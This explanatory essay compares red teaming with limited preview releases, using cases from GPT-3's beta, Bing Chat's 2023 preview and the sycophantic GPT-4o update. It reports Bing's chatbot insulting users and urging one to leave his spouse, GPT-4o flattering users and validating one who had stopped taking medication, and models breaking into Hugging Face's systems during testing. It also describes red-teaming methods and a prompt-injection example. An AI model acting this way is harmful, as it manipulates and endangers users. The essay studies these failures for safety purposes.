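# What limited preview releases catch that pre-release red teaming misses

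## Red teaming and limited previews: what each one tests

Red teaming and limited previews are two ways to find out how an AI system fails before general release, when anyone eligible can use it without being selected. In red teaming, the developer's staff, hired experts or automated attackers deliberately try to make the system fail before it is released. The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one side played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security. In a limited preview, the developer releases the system to a restricted group and watches what happens.

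Large developers usually do red teaming first and then a limited preview. The problems found in a preview are therefore mostly ones that red teamers missed, or that they found and the developer did not fix.

### Forms of red teaming

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red teaming broadly, as organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. Developers' practice is equally broad. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) classify red teaming by who does the testing and how.

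An internal red team is made up of the company's own employees. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft set up its team in 2018 and that by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Employees can start early and work on systems that outsiders can't access because of trade secrets or legal constraints. External red teamers bring expertise the company may lack, for example in medicine, law or a region's politics. OpenAI has used them since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

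In automated red teaming, another AI model writes the attacks, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) often grades the replies. This produces far more attacks than people could write. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how automated attackers tend to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that do not work. To address this, OpenAI trained the attacker with rewards both for succeeding and for writing attacks unlike its earlier ones.

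Developers also combine human and automated testing. Human testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then used its language model GPT-4 to write many more prompts like theirs, and built a repeatable test from them.

A safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, measures kinds of harm that somebody has already described, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues count finding new kinds among a red team's tasks. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI also separates red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists try their own realistic tasks on a model and rate how much it helped them.

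### Previews, A/B tests and general release

The names for previews mostly describe how people get access. In a private beta the developer invites them, and with a waitlist they apply and the developer admits them in batches. A pilot puts the system into one organisation or setting for a limited time, and a partner programme gives early access to chosen companies, often ones that will build on the model. Anthropic says that customers with early access to its Claude Fable 5 model ran their own tests before it launched in June 2026. OpenAI gathered feedback on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, from nearly 200 early-access partners.

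Internal use, in which the developer's staff do real work with an unreleased model, is grouped here with previews because it yields similar evidence, although it is not a release. In both cases, people use the system for hours to do their jobs, without having been asked to break it.

An A/B test resembles a preview in that only some users get the new version. The developer randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares measured outcomes, such as how often people press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. Random assignment makes this a good way to learn which version does better on those measures, but the test can miss a failure that none of them detects, however many users take part. People in a preview know they are trying something new and can complain about anything.

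Limited previews and general releases are not always clearly separate. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". A few days may be long enough to notice a broken safeguard, but not to observe what happens to people who use a model daily for a month. OpenAI also kept Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers after the rest of the product went public.

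### The order of a release

A typical release goes through five stages.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Developer's staff, sometimes outside evaluators | Run fixed sets of prompts and tasks | Scores, such as the share of safe replies |
| Red teaming | Staff, outside experts, attacking models | Try to cause failures, in named areas or freely | The prompts and replies, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it |
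| Internal use | Employees | Their ordinary work | Usage logs, alerts from monitoring, complaints |
| Limited preview | Invited users, applicants, partner companies | Their own tasks, with requests for feedback | Feedback, usage logs, reports of misuse |
| General release | Anyone eligible | Whatever they like | Monitoring data, user reports, incidents |

The stages overlap. Red teamers may get an early version without safeguards, to learn what the bare model can do, or a late version with safeguards on, to look for ways around them. Some red teaming continues after launch. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch.

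OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes an extra step in Astra's release, in which alignment evaluations could block the model from internal use. A period of restricted use followed, and only then could staff more widely use Astra as a coding agent, a model that takes actions with tools as well as answering. Automated monitors checked the model's actions and written reasoning, and paged people who could stop the work. OpenAI says this internal experience shaped the safeguards it launched for customers, including a monitoring system based on the internal one.

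Coverage and exposure are useful for comparing red teaming with limited previews. Coverage is the share of situations in real use that a system's tests represent. Exposure is how much the system has been used, measured in conversations, tasks or users. A red team can try more bioweapons questions in a week than a preview group would ask in a year, so it covers that danger well, but it gives the system almost no exposure to ordinary work.

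For the same reason, a test's failure rate is a poor measure of how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI built one set of Astra's safety tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In another test, Astra withstood 99.79% of automated prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page or an email to turn an agent against its user's wishes. The number of users harmed by the remaining 0.21% would depend on how often users encounter such attacks, which a test made up entirely of attacks cannot measure.

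### Searching and sampling

A red team searches where someone expects harm. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about what might go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would harm. The developer's staff usually choose the first areas because they know the model best, and outside experts then add others. OpenAI's priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and biased images for DALL-E 3.

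A limited preview samples what users do in their own settings, with their own documents and habits, for as long as the developer lets it run, without a list of what to test. The sample is rarely representative, because people who join a waitlist are probably keener than later users, and few of them are criminals.

A red teamer testing an assistant that summarises email might send it a message with hidden text telling it to ignore its instructions and show the user a malicious link. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this attack as an illustration. A few hundred office workers in a pilot would probably never receive such a message, because criminals have little reason to target a product that hardly anyone has.

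Now suppose the same assistant tends to leave out changes of plan that come late in a long thread. Each summary reads well. In the first week, a user checks the summaries against the emails and corrects occasional mistakes. By the fourth week, she has stopped opening the emails, and she misses a meeting that had moved to Tuesday. A red team would have had little reason to look for this problem, because it involves no attacker or forbidden content and the harm depends on a habit that takes weeks to form.

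Red teams also test some ordinary use. Microsoft's red team sometimes plays harmless users. In one operation it asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. In another, testers posed as people in distress while talking to a chatbot. External testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, rather than because of a clever attack. Still, testers play distressed users only because someone thought of distress beforehand.

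### What developers say about its limits

Ahmad and colleagues name four uses for external red teaming: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge and providing an independent view. Testers of DALL-E 2 found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

Red teaming has practical limits. A campaign tests a model at one moment, and developers often change the model afterwards. It takes a lot of time and money. It can harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and handle disturbing material, and knowledge of a successful attack is itself dangerous. As models become more expert, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

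The same paper describes a trade-off over access. Before release, even a version with its safeguards switched on may lack the systems that detect misuse and enforce the rules on accounts. Only the deployed product fully represents the protection that users get, and by then users already have it. A limited preview eases this trade-off by giving a small number of people something close to the real product.

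Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft see context as the main difficulty. The same language model is far riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing, so testing the model alone can miss what matters in the product. They add that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Even after a team finds a prompt that produces a harmful reply, it may not know how often that prompt, or others like it, would do so again. They conclude that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". In UK AISI's view, independent evaluations give a snapshot of a system and cannot yet certify it as safe.

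In both papers, developers describe their own work, and most of their examples are problems that red teams caught. The papers are therefore good evidence of what red teaming can find, but much weaker evidence of how much it misses.

### Days instead of weeks

Some outside testers also had less time in 2026. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted complaints that testers had days to study a model when they once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage caps. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit METR, which studies what AI agents can do, blamed the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

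METR's reports on Anthropic's models give a more mixed picture. They cover capabilities rather than attacks on safeguards, but METR depends on the same kind of access before release. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on a deliberately minimal set of 38 hard software tasks and wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, evaluations and information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access. On November 9, METR (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2 that dated from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier, but they concerned an early snapshot of the model.

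Outside evaluators may need earlier access more than extra days at the end. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these evaluators, who until recently often saw only the final version shortly before release, need the same access as an employee during development. Its main example is an incident that a check of the final version could not have caught. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

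In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the step but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

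Longer and earlier access would deepen the search, but a team with six weeks and full access still has to decide where to look.

Six cases between 2020 and 2026, starting with the private beta of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, are documented well enough in public to examine why testing missed what early use revealed. Testers may not have looked for the failure, or their tests may have been too unlike real use to provoke it. The failure may have been too rare to appear in the trials they ran, or too slow to appear in the time they had. Or someone may have seen a warning, and the developer went ahead anyway. More red teaming can help when nobody has looked for the failure, but it does little when the developer ignores a warning.

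## GPT-3's private beta, 2020 to 2022: misuse that was not predicted

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected outside developers in a private beta, the first well-documented preview of a large language model. Developers' programs sent text to GPT-3 through an API, and the model returned a continuation. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so the company could cut off anyone who misused it. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave this as one reason for not publishing the model. It also wrote that it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

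### Access to the beta

A few organisations piloted the API before its launch, including Reddit, the study app Quizlet and the chatbot company Replika, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. Everyone else had to request access.

Developers admitted to the beta could experiment, but they had to pass a review before releasing an application to the public. OpenAI's reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. They considered an application safer if a person checked the output, if it stuck to one topic, or if it limited the length of inputs and outputs. OpenAI also used quotas and rate limits to restrict how much text an account could generate and how fast.

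The private beta was large. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. No red team could have used the model nearly that much.

OpenAI ended the waitlist on November 18, 2021, letting developers in supported countries sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards made this possible, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. It kept monitoring use and reviewing applications before they went live. It also published a list of banned content, including political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult content too, because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones.

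### What OpenAI expected and what it stopped

OpenAI had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, and disinformation was one of its main worries about GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. It focused particularly on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) and worked with outside experts to demonstrate how a language model could help run one. So when the beta began, OpenAI aimed its rules and detection at the risks this research had suggested. It gives the examples of misleading political content for GPT-3 and malware for Codex, a later model that turns plain language into computer code.

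OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) compared these expectations with experience. OpenAI had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its two examples, spam promoting dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies, had not featured prominently in its first risk assessments. OpenAI had not anticipated some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. It rebuilt its detection around the cases it was seeing, and admitted that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy.

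OpenAI had probably anticipated spam. In its June 2020 launch announcement, it had already listed harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support) as uses for which it would end a developer's access, and it says it meant its rate limits to curb spam or misleading content. So it knew that people might use GPT-3 for spam but underestimated how many would. The racist roleplay looks more like a surprise. A person who does it for private amusement isn't trying to deceive an audience or make money, so someone planning for propagandists could easily overlook them.

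A red teamer could probably have gotten GPT-3 to write an advertisement for a miracle cure within minutes. That would have shown that the model could do it, which was hardly in doubt, but not how many customers would want it to. OpenAI's error was largely a wrong forecast of what people would do, and no one could correct it until those people started using the model.

The GPT-3 beta also doesn't allow a clean comparison between a preview and thorough red teaming, because OpenAI describes no large red-teaming effort on the model beforehand. It compares what it saw in use with its own risk assessments and research. OpenAI at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research artefact, and later wrote that it had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. A broader search before release might at least have identified the racist roleplay as a possibility.

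### The cap on output length

Based on the forecast, OpenAI set a maximum length for GPT-3's outputs as a safeguard. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, and a model that could write them cheaply looked like an obvious danger.

OpenAI then ran a pilot with a small number of customers to find out under what conditions it could safely allow longer texts. Length restrictions turned out to have little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short texts that amplify misleading content, or make it look popular, could be the greater risk.

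The result makes sense in hindsight, because a 30-word fake comment fits under any reasonable cap on output length, and someone who wants a thousand comments can make a thousand requests. The cap mostly restricts people with an honest reason to write at length. Yet a red team could easily have made the cap seem justified by getting GPT-3 to write a long, persuasive, false article and reporting this as a serious capability. OpenAI had to watch what customers did with longer outputs to learn whether the cap prevented misuse.

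Still, the pilot is weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of customers, the number of violations or the lengths it compared. Customers whom a company picks for a pilot have good reason to behave well, and a propagandist is unlikely to be among them. The pilot therefore suggests only that length had little to do with the violations OpenAI could see among such customers. It did not test what an influence operation would do with unlimited text, so OpenAI's view that short texts could be worse rested on judgement.

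### Why academic safety tests did not help

OpenAI had also used safety datasets from academic research, and found that they often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some were too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although GPT-3's customers wanted it to write. The prompts differed in style from real ones and left out the setting in which someone would use the answer. The datasets also did not test whether a model obeyed a safety instruction in its prompt. And they omitted kinds of output that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse, such as erotic content, a connection that a researcher without access to usage records would have had trouble discovering.

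Five months later, OpenAI's researchers measured part of the gap in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how they built a filter for harmful text. Real traffic differed from the public datasets. Its texts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples that showed the model what to do, while many of the public texts were short passages from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia.

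Researchers trained versions of a harmful-text filter on different data and tested each on real traffic. They scored each version from 0 to 1, and the score is higher when the filter finds harmful texts without raising false alarms.

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
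| All of the above, plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The column for hateful content gives the fairer comparison, because the researchers designed many of the synthetic examples to correct mistakes about hate. Even so, somewhat fewer real samples improved the score about twice as much as the synthetic ones did. The filter was almost useless for detecting self-harm content until it was trained on real traffic.

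These results concern a filter, not GPT-3 itself, but a safety test made from the same public texts would have had the same blind spots. OpenAI later went further by replaying whole conversations from real use through unreleased models.

Red teaming was still useful. Markov and colleagues report that testers inside the company, by deliberately trying odd inputs, found that the filter gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

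### How much the beta can prove

OpenAI published no counts of misuse by type. In 2022 it said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. The figure of "hundreds of actors" also covers more than three months after the waitlist ended, so it doesn't show how many OpenAI caught during the private beta.

In the filter study's random sample of traffic, 3.4% of texts contained some kind of undesired content. Sexual content was the most common at 1.49%, followed by harassment at 0.55%, violence at 0.48%, hate at 0.17% and self-harm at 0.09%. But the filter had no categories for spam, disinformation or malware, the categories needed to check OpenAI's forecast. The figures also count texts, not people, so one user could account for many of them.

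Detection is a more serious problem, because a political comment can read the same whether a citizen or a paid operator asked for it. A racist fantasy is recognisable from its words, and an advertisement for a fake remedy is almost as recognisable. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes looking for patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than at isolated exchanges with the model. If OpenAI mostly judged single texts in 2021, it would have caught the spammers but missed many of the propagandists.

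OpenAI had, however, aimed its early detection at political misuse, so it was more likely to find influence operations than misuse it was not looking for. It's also possible that few propagandists came, because they would have had to get past a waitlist and then, to launch an application, explain to a reviewer who their users were. In that case, the access rules helped keep influence operations rare, and their rarity was a poor guide to what would happen once anyone could sign up.

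OpenAI caught people misusing GPT-3 in ways it had not prepared for. The cases it caught don't show that such misuse was more common than influence operations, because an unknown number of those operations may have gone unnoticed.

### Whether the predicted misuse arrived

Influence campaigns did appear in OpenAI's public reports about two years after the 2022 account. In May 2024 the company said it had disrupted five in three months, according to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*. Such campaigns may have begun after the beta, or OpenAI may have become better at finding them.

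In its 2026 reports, OpenAI rated the impact of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (least) to 6 (most). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) placed two operations, one about Argentina and one about Africa, at the low end of 4. They had little effect on social media, but news sites published some of their articles. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave a 1 to a network from China that ordered short comments in bulk, and reported that most of its posts attracted little or no engagement. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gave a low 3 to a campaign that used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting a supposed research institute.

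In these cases, articles did better than comments, which fits poorly with OpenAI's belief in 2022 that short texts could be the greater risk. The original fear of misleading articles now looks more reasonable than it did after the pilot. But there are only a few cases, and OpenAI chose which to publish and rated them itself. OpenAI also thinks the AI-written text was not decisive. Posts from the same batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and the posting account's popularity seemed to matter more.

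A Russian operation in Latin America is a stronger example. OpenAI rated it 5 in October 2026, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to write campaign material. Neither a limit on output length nor a propaganda filter would have done much to stop them.

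The 2026 reports also strengthen the suspicion that OpenAI missed operations during the beta. OpenAI began investigating the African campaign only after a lead from Meta, which could see the Facebook pages where the text was posted. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort behind the campaign also ran AI models on the operators' own computers, where OpenAI can't see their output.

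## Bing Chat's preview, 2023: failures in long conversations

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft began a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing. It included a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not yet public. Millions of people joined the waitlist, according to Silicon Republic, and within about a week Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries.

Like OpenAI with GPT-3, Microsoft limited access partly to find out how people might misuse the product. The biggest surprise was that when testers simply talked to the chatbot for a long time, it insulted some of them and told one that it loved him.

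### The first week

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, was trying the chatbot when it began complaining about news coverage of its mistakes. It then called him ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to an NPR report that GBH published.

On February 14, Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for two hours. The chatbot called itself Sydney, an old Microsoft code name, told Roose that it loved him, and insisted that his marriage was unhappy and he should end it. When he changed the subject to buying a rake, it gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then declared its love again. Mollman (2023) noted in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* that Roose admitted he had been trying to push the system out of its comfort zone.

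Microsoft reviewed the first seven days of the preview in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In chats of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft explained that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought the copying took so much prompting that most people would never run into it.

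Both explanations fit the way the system worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), each time a user wrote something, Bing sent the model that message, the recent conversation, the top search results and standing instructions on how to behave. As the conversation grew, the instructions could make up a smaller share of this material. The conversation presumably included the chatbot's own earlier replies, so one hostile answer may have made the next more likely.

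Microsoft published no experiment that separated the effect of a chat's length from the effect of the user's tone. It could have compared long chats on dull subjects, short chats with a rude user and long chats with a rude user. The distinction matters because limiting the length of chats does little about a model that copies a rude user's tone as early as the second message. Length also can't explain every bad reply. Silicon Republic described strange answers to basic questions, including one in which the chatbot argued with a user that the year was 2022, but the publication warned that such conversations were hard to confirm.

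### The limit on turns

On February 17, ten days into the preview, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that most testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began declining to discuss its feelings or Sydney.

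Many testers wanted longer chats back. The following Tuesday, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) reported that they had reached 15 and 150 by March 14. Microsoft was changing the product daily throughout the preview, so the return of longer chats doesn't show how much the original limit had helped.

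Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful" among the testers, who by then numbered a million. That comparison makes the failure look rarer than it probably was, because the handful included only cases Microsoft knew about and most testers never had a long chat. The bad cases should be compared with the number of long conversations. Microsoft said 1% of conversations reached 50 messages, so if each tester had just one conversation, about 10,000 would have been that long.

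In the preview's first week, 71% of testers' ratings of AI-powered answers were positive. Most of those answers did not come from two-hour chats, and rare failures can go unnoticed when overall ratings are good, as happened again with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

### What GPT-4's red teamers had looked for

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than 50 contributed before the model's launch in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists 12 areas of risk that OpenAI explored, including weapons, cybersecurity, privacy, disinformation and users' overreliance on the model. The list does not include behaviour in long conversations or hostility towards users. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

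Testers who deliberately probed an early version could get it to produce harassing and demeaning content. But in the card's examples, a user asks for abuse aimed at somebody else, such as a threatening letter, whereas Bing's chatbot abused the person it was talking to.

Testers who studied political propaganda came closer to anticipating the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reproduces the card, notes that GPT-4 was especially good at "following the lead" of the user, picking up even subtle hints in a prompt. This resembles Microsoft's explanation that the chatbot copied its user's tone. But OpenAI discussed it under disinformation, because it worried that the model would write in favour of autocratic governments. Readers of that passage therefore had little reason to think of a lonely or bored person chatting to a search engine.

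The card also recommended testing powerful AI systems in context for harmful feedback loops between people and machines. OpenAI's example was that recommendation systems can polarise their users, but a chat in which the user and the chatbot pick up each other's hostility is also such a loop.

At least one red teamer gave a broader warning. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recalls supporting the launch but telling OpenAI that it did not have the model "anywhere close to under control". OpenAI had provided a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when asked how to kill as many people as possible. OpenAI could have fixed every such failure to refuse, which was what the warning was about, without learning anything about long chats.

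GPT-4's red teaming is an imperfect comparison for Bing's preview. Bing ran a version of GPT-4 customised for search, with Microsoft's own instructions and filters, and different tuning can make the same underlying model behave differently. OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card after Bing's failures in long conversations, and describes it as incomplete. The card therefore shows where OpenAI directed its testers, but not whether they would have found those failures if they had been testing Bing.

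Microsoft staff began red teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, before anyone had added safeguards. A team of experts then ran many rounds of red teaming on the Bing chatbot before the preview, and other testers looked for shortcomings without acting as attackers. Even so, Microsoft writes that it learned during the preview that very long chats could cause a problem it called "conversational drift".

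### "Impossible to discover in the lab"

The day after Roose's chat, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

This is partly true of O'Brien's case. The chatbot was complaining about press coverage of its errors, and little or no such coverage existed before the preview. A tester could still have put invented articles among the search results.

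Roose's case is much harder to defend as an example of what red teaming misses. He found the failure by pushing the chatbot for two hours, which is what red teamers do. A tester who did the same in January, before the preview began, could probably have found a similar failure.

Microsoft could also have automated the search for these failures. Its 2023 account describes a tool for measuring harmful content in conversations. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and an AI model followed them while playing the user in chats with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results, using guidelines that staff refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. A template could have told the simulated user to chat for 30 turns, ask about the chatbot's feelings and then criticise it. Microsoft doesn't say when it built the tool, and it may not have been ready by February, but a tester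 could have held the same conversation by hand.

Nobody had a reason to write that template. Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to have hours-long conversations that turned personal. In its review of the first week, Microsoft listed "social entertainment" among the uses it "didn't fully envision". Employees testing a search engine tend to ask for information and stop once they have an answer, and a hundred more employees doing the same would not have found the problem.

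Microsoft made a more modest claim than Scott's in a later post, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, writing that long and intricate chats were not something it would "typically find with internal testing". That plausibly describes how the company tested, but it doesn't mean the company couldn't have tested differently.

Microsoft also had good reasons to expect long, personal chats. By December 2016, someone had talked with Zo, one of its earlier chatbots, for 1,229 turns over almost ten hours. Earlier that year, Microsoft had released another chatbot, Tay, on Twitter and taken it offline in less than a day, after it began posting slurs. Matsakis (2023) argued in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that executives should have known how chatbots behave when users provoke them. Bing also encouraged users to continue by placing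 suggested messages under each reply.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged to NPR that a developer trying to anticipate every kind of interaction might take so long that competitors would undercut it. But he didn't think Microsoft had released the chatbot responsibly, given how many people it would reach. The preview had a million testers, which is very large for a limited release.

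### The complaint from India

Eleven weeks before the preview began, on November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta reported the behaviour on Microsoft's support forum, in a post about a chatbot called Sydney. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Asked how to give feedback, it said that it did not learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior".

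Another user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied to the complaint was puzzled and asked whether it was about Bing.

Few people noticed the thread until Ben Schmidt, of the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it on February 20, 2023. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resemble what Roose and others later saw. Willison (2023) pointed out in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the post dates from a week before ChatGPT launched, so Gupta could not have been imitating stories about Bing's preview.

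Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In the same message, which a reader quoted under a newsletter post by Marcus, he said his team had been focusing on accuracy, security and responsible AI issues. He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

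Bloomberg, however, reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix disturbing replies like these. If so, somebody at the company knew about the problem before February. But in the statement Bloomberg quotes, Microsoft mentions using "insights" from earlier tests, not hostile replies.

Microsoft said publicly that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If so, Gupta had complained about a different system from the one in the preview.

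This answer became less convincing in 2026. After an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which it had previously denied, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up to review models before their first release. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also described the episode in court. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that the companies needed to be seen following their own safety procedures as the technology grew more powerful. It is still unclear which model Gupta was using, because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for two years and may have run several.

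The model's age matters less than Microsoft's answer implied, because a complaint about an older chatbot can still be used to test its successor. Microsoft could have spent an afternoon in the lab before February sending Gupta's messages to the new chatbot.

Microsoft could not have learned from one complaint how common the problem was, and Matsakis concedes that executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts. Still, the India test did what a preview is supposed to do, because an ordinary user ran into a serious failure and reported it. The representative who answered Gupta seemed not to know that the chatbot existed, and Microsoft then launched a preview with the same kind of failure to far more people.

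## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a small user test that missed the problem

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users, who liked it. Three days after releasing the update to everyone, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of the truth or their interests.

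The trial was an A/B test, not a preview like Bing's, so OpenAI did not ask the users to report problems. Still, people were using the new model for their own purposes before its release. Such use is supposed to expose failures, but the trial made OpenAI more confident in a bad update.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

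Users had complained from the start. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user jokingly asking about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replying that the idea "has potential".

Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users were probably testing the model rather than confiding in it. But OpenAI itself wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

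### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

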